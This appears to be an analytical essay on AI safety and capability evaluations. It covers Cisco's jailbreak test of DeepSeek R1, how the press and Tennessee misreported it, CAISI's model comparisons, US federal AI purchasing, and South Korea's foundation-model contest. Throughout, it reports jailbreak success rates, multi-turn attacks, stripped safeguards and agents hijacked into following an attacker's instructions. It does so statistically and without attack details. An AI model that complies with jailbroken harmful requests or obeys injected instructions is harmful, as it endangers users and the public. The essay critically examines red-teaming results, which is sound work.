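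Cisco had a commercial interest in an alarming result. In its post, it recommends that companies use third-party guardrails and says the testing method is similar to the one in its AI Defense product. The numbers may still be right, and the chart is unflattering to American models too. But the text of the post contrasts R1 with other leading models that showed "at least partial resistance", which in Llama's case meant blocking two requests out of 50. Later in the year, Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity White Paper* (2025) described a test of DeepSeek with "over 100 adversarial prompts", again with a 100% attack success rate. Either Cisco ran a second test or the white paper misdescribes the first.

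### "Failed every single test"

Much of the press coverage compared R1 with only the safest models or with none. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, wrote that R1 "failed every single test" and compared it only with o1-preview, whose 26% attack success rate was the furthest from R1's in the chart. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* compared R1 with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tom's Guide's *Cisco study shows DeepSeek is very susceptible to attacks* gave no figures for rival models and mentioned that the US Navy and Italy had banned the app.

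Other outlets did report Llama's 96%. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* included it but still called R1 the least secure mainstream model to have undergone such a test. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* also included it, but attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* named all six models and gave the range of their results.

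CX Today, a trade publication, read the chart best, noting that R1 was not considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o but trailed the others by a wide margin. A reader commenting under Cisco's post made much the same point, which was clear without a confidence interval. Dyos, Gizmodo, SecurityWeek, TechRadar and Tom's Guide all left out the margin of error, but printing all six rates would probably have helped their readers more than including it.

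R1 had already done badly in another audit that week. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave chatbots false claims and checked whether they debunked them. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek debunked them only 17% of the time and came tenth out of 11. NewsGuard runs this comparison every month but names a chatbot only when it first adds it, because it considers the problem common to the whole industry. DeepSeek therefore got a public rank while its ten rivals stayed anonymous, and readers couldn't see which well-known chatbot did worse or how close the ninth-placed one was.

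### Tennessee's table

In its March assessment, the Tennessee council wrote that R1 had a 100% attack success rate in Cisco's test, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. The assessment's "Comparative Risk Analysis" table repeats both figures and adds 36% for Google Gemini. Cisco's chart, however, shows attack success rates of 86% for GPT-4o and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Both of Tennessee's figures are exactly 100 minus Cisco's, so they match the share of attacks that each model blocked. Gemini's 36% could be Claude's success rate copied from the wrong bar, but that wouldn't explain the other figure, 14%, because no model in the chart had that success rate. Someone evidently reported the share of attacks blocked as the share that succeeded, but only for the American models. The council may not have made the mistake, since its reference list doesn't include Cisco's post and it cites a banking security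 news site and a security company's blog for this passage.

The swap changed GPT-4o's figure by 72 points, more than seven times the sampling error of about 10 points either way. It also widened the gap between R1 and GPT-4o from 14 points to 86. R1's figure was right, so the swap mainly made GPT-4o look far safer than it was. An agency that relied on the table might give staff or the public a chatbot built on GPT-4o without adding the protections that Cisco's result suggested it needed.

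Much of the council's other evidence on harmful content came from Enkrypt AI, another company that sells AI security. BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds* lists the main results. R1 was three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus, four times as toxic as GPT-4o, four times as vulnerable to generating insecure code as o1 and 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output. These ratios can't be used to rank the models because the rival changes from one result to the next. Large ratios are also unstable when the rival's rate is low. If a rival gives four harmful answers in a hundred and R1 gives 44, two more or two fewer from the rival would change the ratio from 11 to about seven or 22.

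Tennessee's document gives R1 a harmful-prompt success rate of 45% in one place and a jailbreak success rate of 91% in another, as well as Cisco's 100%. The figures come from different tests with different requests and attacks, so they don't contradict each other. But the council didn't explain this, and a reader could easily think all three measure the same thing.

### What the bans rested on

Tennessee banned the app a day before Cisco published its test. According to the council's timeline, the council discussed blocking the app on 29 January, and the state's technology office blocked it on 30 January. The council later used the test as part of its case for keeping the ban.

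Krebs on Security (2025) cites a 30 January report that US congressional offices had been warned not to use DeepSeek. The chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives restricted it on official devices because criminals were already using it to spread malicious software. The Pentagon, NASA and the Navy blocked or banned it for their staff around the same time.

Texas announced its ban on 31 January, the same day as Cisco's post. Lathan (2025), in *Texas governor orders ban on DeepSeek, RedNote for government devices*, called it the first state to restrict the chatbot in this way, although Tennessee's timeline puts its own block a day earlier. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* gave the risk of espionage by the Chinese Communist Party as the reason for the order. The order also covered two social media apps, RedNote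 and Lemon8, and three share-trading apps, none of which was banned for answering harmful requests. FOX 7 Austin's *Gov. Greg Abbott bans RedNote, DeepSeek on government devices* (2025) describes the order as an extension of the state's 2022 ban on TikTok. When Texas lengthened its list a year later, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) again gave Chinese affiliation as the criterion.

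Italy blocked the app to protect users' data, also by 31 January. Tennessee's timeline dates bans by Taiwan, Australia, South Korea, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia and Iowa to 3 February or later, but it lists Texas and Congress in the same group, so it isn't a reliable guide to the order of events. The timing alone doesn't show that Cisco's test influenced these governments, though some of them may well have known about it.

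Governments had plenty of other reasons to ban DeepSeek. The security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of data, including users' chats. On 5 February, *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's website contained code that could send login details to China Mobile, which the US had barred from operating in the country. NowSecure found that the mobile app sent data over the internet unencrypted, according to Gizmodo's *Cybersecurity Experts Warn of DeepSeek Vulnerabilities as Governments Ban App*.

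These problems concern what happens to the information people type in, but a jailbreak test only measures whether the model complies with harmful requests. An official who pastes a confidential file into the app exposes it even if the model refuses every such request. Banning the app from government devices protects these files but does almost nothing to prevent the misuse Cisco tested for, because anyone can still download R1 and run it elsewhere.

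The council also advised blocking models derived from DeepSeek's and writing contracts that stop suppliers from using them. Cisco's result was more relevant to this advice. A supplier can run such a model on its own American servers without sending anything to China, so the case against it depends more on how the model behaves. But a true rate of 93% instead of 100% would hardly have changed the advice. With the correct figure for GPT-4o, the council might have asked for extra safeguards on American models as well.

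### Larger tests since then

Three days after Cisco's post, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which tested other companies' models as well as DeepSeek's. It found that people could easily remove the safeguards from R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, all of which customers could retrain for their own purposes.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has since run its own tests of DeepSeek models. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a testing project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also came later and found a much smaller gap between DeepSeek and a Google model than Cisco had. On 96 jailbreak attempts, an updated R1 scored 39.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 34.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.2%, where higher is worse. With so few attempts, the 9-point gap between R1 and Gemini is at the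 edge of what the test could detect. On 120 harmful requests without a jailbreak, the scores were even closer, at 30.0%, 28.3% and 26.7% in the same order.

In November 2025 Cisco tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.1. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models*, Cisco used more than 1,000 prompts per model, which keeps the sampling error to about 3 points at most. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that success rates ranged from 25.86% for a small Google model to more than 92% for the most vulnerable model, a spread far too wide to be noise.

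R1's weakness persisted in a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, which FAR.AI tested in May 2026 with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* reported that the model refused every direct request, but that between 98% and 100% of attacks succeeded in every area. DeepSeek had apparently made its model better at refusing direct requests, but little better at resisting attempts to get around those refusals.

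Cisco now publishes its own ranking, the LLM Security Leaderboard, which Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley introduced in March 2026. It gives equal weight to single-message and conversational attacks. Cisco's statistical methods have improved a great deal since the DeepSeek test. For *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models, none of them DeepSeek's. Conley and Chang reported confidence intervals, warned readers not to make much of small differences in rank, and noted that the order could change if they ran the test again.

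The models' ranking also depends heavily on the kind of attack. Single prompts succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro 18% of the time, and conversational attacks 73% of the time. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the rates were 34% and 8%, the lowest conversational rate of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind at 11%. With about 466 conversational attacks per model, the gap between Nova and Claude is about 1.7 standard errors, and the true uncertainty is larger because each conversation contributed about five attacks. So even this much larger test doesn't show which of the two resists conversational attacks better.

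## US government model evaluations and federal purchasing

Governments began banning DeepSeek's app in January 2025. Eight months later, on 30 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a full comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* described the comparison as the first comprehensive assessment of its kind by a government agency.

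CAISI is part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency, and isn't a regulator. As NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains, the centre makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and compares American systems with those of adversaries. It also works with other NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. That job gives it an interest in American models coming out ahead, which is a good reason to check its methods but isn't evidence that its numbers are wrong.

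The centre has changed its name twice. NIST records that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. It has since become CAISSI, apparently because of a directive of 29 September 2026. *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (The News International, 2026) reports that the directive made federal agencies adopt the term "super intelligence".

### The 2025 comparison with DeepSeek

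CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

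The 86-point gap in the jailbreak results is too large for noise to explain. Even with only 50 requests per model, the margin of error on that gap would be about 10 points. The scores that CAISI reprinted in its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking show that the capability results are less one-sided than Lutnick's summary.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
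|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

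V3.1 trailed GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks, by more than 30 points on Cybench but by less than one on MMLU-Pro. It beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight, and Opus 4 on three. Some of these differences are probably noise. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, which alone gives a score near 78% a standard error of more than 7 points. "Dominates" is a fair description of GPT-5's results and of the results on cyber tasks, but not of American models in general.

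CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its warnings that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model was not a claim that it was better in general. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software and cyber, where the gap was largest, but the article wrongly reported 20% as the gap across all tasks. It also converted an American model's 35% lower cost into a 35% higher cost for DeepSeek, but the correct figure is about 54%.

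In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, called the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford objected that CAISI had left out Llama, Mistral and older American models, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak, and had used private benchmarks that nobody else could reproduce. The first objection has some force. CAISI did include an open American model, gpt-oss, which Hartford considers very easy to jailbreak, but NIST's summary combines the American models' jailbreak results into a single figure. A buyer choosing between open models would want to see the gpt-oss result separately. Hartford is also right that the evaluation offered no evidence of spyware in the downloadable models, although CAISI's jailbreak and hijacking results don't depend on the models containing spyware.

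### How CAISI arrives at a lag of eight months

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To calculate this lag, CAISI started with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI's version uses the same formula as Arena, with a task in place of the opposing model, so a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty.

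CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five equally weighted domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). The full calculation estimated models' abilities using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI reported the estimates on Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 ±28, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 ±27 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ±28. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

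CAISI then finds when American models reached the same level of ability, which lets it express the gap in time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a trend line for each country. Its July report on another Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), explains that each line runs through the country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country, starting with OpenAI's o1.

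The scores and trend lines have 95% intervals, but CAISI gave none for the eight months. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or 57 a month. With a margin of 28 points on each model, the difference between V4 and GPT-5 has a margin of about 40 points, or 0.7 months. Up to Opus 4.6 in February, the frontier rose more slowly, by about 33 points a month, and at that rate 40 points equal 1.2 months. By this rough calculation, sampling noise adds an uncertainty of only about a month either way.

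The choice of tests matters more. The table compares CAISI's results with those in the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and with DeepSeek's own estimate, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI did not state a lag in months for GLM-5.2, so those two figures come from the release dates.

| Model | Tester | Tests | Closest earlier models | Lag |
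|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Reasoning and agent tasks | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber only | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
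| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's own data put V4 level with models about two months old. DeepSeek made a more modest claim in its technical paper, so it and CAISI disagreed less than CAISI's comparison suggests.

The fall from eight months to six between May and July should also be read cautiously, because CAISI changed its tests. The May suite included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 79%. As the only test of abstract reasoning, it carried a fifth of the weight. By July CAISI had dropped it and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On the seven benchmarks outside cyber on which both models were tested, GLM-5.2 and V4 were never more than 2.1 points apart, and none of the differences was statistically significant.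 GLM-5.2 may well be the better model, and CAISI sensibly said only that it was "probably" the most capable open model, but these scores don't support a claim of two months of progress.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, highlighted CAISI's May finding that the gap between open models and the American frontier was growing. But UK AISI found that the lag in cyber had shrunk, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Both findings can be true, because when the leading models improve quickly, the gap in points can grow even while open models take fewer months to reach any given level.

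### Objections to the tests and the reference models

CAISI relies partly on private tests because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or not. DeepSeek's V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but 34 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to familiar benchmarks, or PortBench may be harder and separate strong models better. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, so Hartford's complaint about private tests still applies.

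CAISI responded to the suspicion that it picks tests to make Chinese models look bad by saying it had committed to its benchmark suite in advance. This is a good safeguard, stronger than most developers offer when they announce their own results, but it covers the overall score and not every chart. In the chart contrasting its findings with DeepSeek's, CAISI included only benchmarks on which V4 lagged. The full table includes several on which V4 came within a few points of the best American model.

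The cost comparison depends heavily on the reference model. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. UK AISI instead compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which performed about as well on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Excluding expensive models is reasonable for finding out whether an American company sells a model as cheap and as good as V4, but it omits the comparisons in which DeepSeek's price advantage is largest.

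CAISI reported that its tests were sensitive to the harness as well. For the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 evaluation, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI ran the American models without some of their safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This suits a study of maximum capability, but an agency would buy the version with the safeguards on.

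Some of the published margins of error are probably too narrow. In early July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24% on the same benchmark, though the testers may have changed the settings. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, each with up to 16 milestones. The published errors are about what one would get by treating every milestone in three runs as an independent result. But milestones on the same task are steps towards the same attack, so their results are unlikely to be independent. The Kimi assessment was more open about this kind of weakness, explaining that Kimi K3's overall cyber score had an unusually wide interval because it rested on this one benchmark.

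### What politicians did with the results

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios in 2025 that he hoped CAISI's report would bring more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The bill was still a proposal then, and his remark is not evidence that the report won it any votes.

The case for a ban did not depend on the report. The House Select Committee on the CCP had already accused DeepSeek, in April's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), of sending users' data to China, censoring answers and apparently building its model with stolen American technology. The committee opened with an unnamed American executive's estimate that the US lead in AI was closer to three months than to 18. Five months later Lutnick argued that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Politicians treated both a narrow lead and a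 wide one as reasons to be wary of DeepSeek, so measuring the lead more precisely would hardly have changed their position.

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. A week earlier, President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced models. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, cited reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test results, and asked the administration to let it keep publishing them (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models and said its work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

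CAISI kept publishing about Chinese models, releasing its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and its Kimi K3 results on 23 July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It is unknown whether Budd's letter helped. These evaluations mostly use American models as the standard of comparison, so the public learns much less from them about the dangers of American models, which the government also buys.

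The GLM-5.2 results were also less useful as a simple argument against Chinese AI. CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models. A buyer who had read only the 2025 report might expect every Chinese model to be as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's.

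### What the purchasing rules require

Federal agencies buy AI under rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, set minimum requirements for AI purchases in general. Memo M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, added requirements for large language models. These models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, acknowledge uncertainty and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

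*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) gives the fullest criticism. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigns for stricter rules. Under the December memo, a vendor must disclose inappropriate uses, supply documents describing its model, system or data, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. OMB notes that these documents often include benchmark scores, but it doesn't set a minimum level of detail or specify which assessments a vendor should run.

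Hickok's main objection is that vendors can therefore evaluate their own models, using tests they choose and can tune the models to pass. The April memo requires independent evaluation, according to Hickok, but the December memo doesn't mention it for language models. Complaints usually go to the vendor rather than the government. Agencies must change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the major developers already had contracts.

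Self-reporting is practical because a small agency can't run 19 benchmarks before buying a writing assistant, and a vendor already has most of the results. But it works poorly for political neutrality, because there is no agreed test and every vendor has a reason to choose one that its model passes. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public purchasing officials, who wanted meaningful transparency and robust evaluations.

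In Hickok's account, neither memo refers to a public ranking. Agencies don't have to buy a model that ranks in the top ten on Arena or has a good safety grade. Benchmark scores enter the process through the vendor's own documents, and a low-scoring model can still qualify if those documents meet the requirements.

CAISI's March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, could partly fill the gap. According to NIST's notice, CAISI will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to models from several companies. The government had said that it had no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers" for models on USAi. With CAISI's help, agencies could compare models on tests that the vendors didn't choose. How much safer this makes agencies depends on whether a bad result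 can keep a model off the platform, and an agreement to support evaluation doesn't by itself give CAISI a veto.

USAi's list of vendors shows little sign that rank decided which companies were included. The list has OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but also Amazon and Microsoft, neither of which had a model of its own in Arena's top ten in early September 2026. Agencies already buy a great deal of software and computing from both companies, which probably explains their inclusion better than rank does.

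### Anthropic and xAI

The government's purchasing choices differed from the views of the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which gave Anthropic its highest grade and xAI an F. If safety grades had steered federal purchasing, Anthropic would have been a favoured supplier and xAI a doubtful one. The institute published these latest grades in July 2026, after the decisions described here, so the grades couldn't have influenced them.

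By early March 2026 the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was directing his department to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries. The label effectively bars companies that do business with the Pentagon from using Anthropic's technology. Trump told every federal agency to stop using it immediately. Axios described the action as a penalty for Anthropic's safety standards.

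DeepSeek had no such designation, although the Navy and the Pentagon had banned their own staff from using it. A staff ban keeps a product off official computers, while the designation also forces contractors to choose between the supplier and the government. DeepSeek therefore faced a narrower restriction than Anthropic, even though CAISI had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than the reference models, which included Anthropic's Opus 4.

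Capability rankings didn't protect Anthropic either. According to Axios, the Pentagon had called its models superior to the alternatives, and the military had recently used them during the US intervention in Iran. Four months after the break, Anthropic's Mythos Preview ranked first on five of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. It scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, 16.5 points ahead of second-placed GPT-5.5. That gap is far too large to be noise, even if the published errors are several times too small. CAISI had tested Anthropic's models with some safeguards switched off, which probably required the company's help, so its cooperation with the government evidently hadn't stopped completely.

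Noise played no part in the decision, because nobody was choosing between close scores. The effect on safety looks harmful, because companies that limit the use of their models have now seen how those limits can hurt them. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned in Axios of a chilling effect on innovation that could benefit Chinese laboratories with different ethical standards. However, this was a dispute between a company and the country's most senior officials, so it is weaker evidence of how an ordinary purchasing officer picks a model.

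xAI's case is closer to routine purchasing. In September 2025 it signed an 18-month contract to supply its chatbot Grok to federal agencies for $0.42 each. OpenAI was charging $1 under a contract that ran until August 2026. At these prices an agency has little reason to ask whether one model scores two points higher than another. The companies presumably expect to gain from having federal workers get used to their products, and the savings may look less impressive when the contracts come up for renewal.

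Grok is also available on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that more than 3 million military and civilian personnel can access. Hickok's organisation and other groups had warned OMB that Grok broke the government's neutrality rules. They cited its conspiracy theories about South Africa and answers that questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. xAI published no model card when it released Grok 4. It acknowledged political bias in a later card but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce it, and the card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had not imposed any and was still expanding its use of Grok.

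## South Korea's contest for state-backed AI models

South Korea has written a public ranking into a contest for public money, whereas US purchasing rules don't refer to such rankings. In June 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, the South Korean government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which Koreans shorten to Dokpamo. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products. Five teams entered, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage. The Ministry of Science and ICT tests and ranks their models in stages and removes teams after each stage.

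The main prize is computing power. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reports that the ministry provided about 500 of Nvidia's B200 chips in late 2025 and 768 in the first half of 2026, and planned around 1,000 for the second half. The budget for the second-half chips is 40 billion won, very roughly $30 million, for each of the three teams still in the contest. Teams also receive data and the right to call themselves a "K-AI company", according to Digital Today.

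### Why Naver lost its place

The ministry had planned to drop one team in the first round, but on 15 January 2026 it dropped two. Venture Square reports that NC AI's combined score was too low. Naver Cloud's score put it in the top four, but the ministry ruled that its model was not original enough.

The project is meant to produce models that Korean teams have trained from scratch. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* attributes Naver's exclusion to the weights of its encoder, the component that converts input for the rest of the model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so a team that takes them from someone else's model has not trained that part itself. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria*, the evaluation did not take Naver's explanation into account.

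More testing would not have kept Naver in the contest, because it was eliminated under a rule rather than for its rank. NC AI's case is harder to judge because the ministry published only the leading team's score in each category. Outsiders can't tell whether NC AI missed fourth place by ten points or by a fraction of a point.

The ministry then offered a replacement place and let the two dropped teams apply again. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all said they weren't considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The place went to a start-up, Motif Technologies. In October, documents submitted to parliament showed that five of the eight reviewers who chose the extra team had judged earlier stages, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. Three of them had sat on the January panel. When the same few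 people judge repeatedly, any preferences they share carry over from one round to the next.

### The August scores

The second round was scored out of 100 points, in five parts. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index counted for 25 points, and a set of tests from Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) counted for 15. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points after reading documents from the teams and questioning the teams. People who had tried the models awarded the other 25, with 15 decided by 49 chief executives of AI start-ups and 10 by 185 members of the public.

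Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives every team's result.

| Part | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA tests | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Start-up executives | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
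| General public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated by a margin of 3.2 points. The published scores include no margins of error and no indication that any test was repeated. At the briefing on 18 August, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called the gaps in all three categories very small, according to 안's *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (2026).

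The margin of error can be estimated roughly, with some guesswork. Suppose that individual ratings on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, that the experts' preference for LG over Motif varied by three points from one expert to the next, and that the index was about as noisy as its later version 5.0. The standard error of the gap between LG and Motif is then about 1.3 points, mostly because the expert panel was so small. Motif's deficit is about 2.5 times that, so a different set of judges would probably have eliminated it too. This estimate leaves out noise in the NIA tests, and the experts may have disagreed more than it assumes, since Kim notes that some of them gave Motif high marks.

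The order of the top three is much less certain. SK Telecom led LG by 1.6 points and Upstage by 0.7, and on the same assumptions both gaps are well within the noise. The order made no difference in August because all three advanced.

### How much depended on the formula

Motif objected that its 16-point lead over LG on the index, 47 to 31, had shrunk to about four points in the contest. The published figures match a division by four, which turns a score out of 100 into one out of 25. A column, 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, defended the smaller gap as a sensible correction for the index's uncertainty, but the ministry doesn't seem to have corrected for anything.

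That conversion still disadvantages a team whose strongest result is on the index, because even the best models score far below 100 on it. Claude Opus 5, which led the index in August with 63, would have earned less than 16 of the 25 points. The table shows how the two lowest teams would have fared if the same results had been scored with other formulas.

| Formula | Motif | LG | Last of the four |
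|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 65.8 | 69.0 | Motif |
| All 40 benchmark points from the index, none from NIA | 60.2 | 60.8 | Motif |
| Best team on the index gets all 25 points, the others in proportion | 78.9 | 77.6 | LG |
| Best team in each of the five parts gets full points, the others in proportion | 89.8 | 90.3 | Motif |

Motif would have survived under only one of these alternatives, the one that favours the part it won. Under the other two it would have lost by about half a point, a margin that a few different judges could easily have reversed. The result is therefore fairly robust to noise in the scores, but much less robust to reasonable changes in the formula. The ministry's best answer is that it fixed the formula in advance. It said it had consulted the four teams several times and that none objected when it announced the final version.

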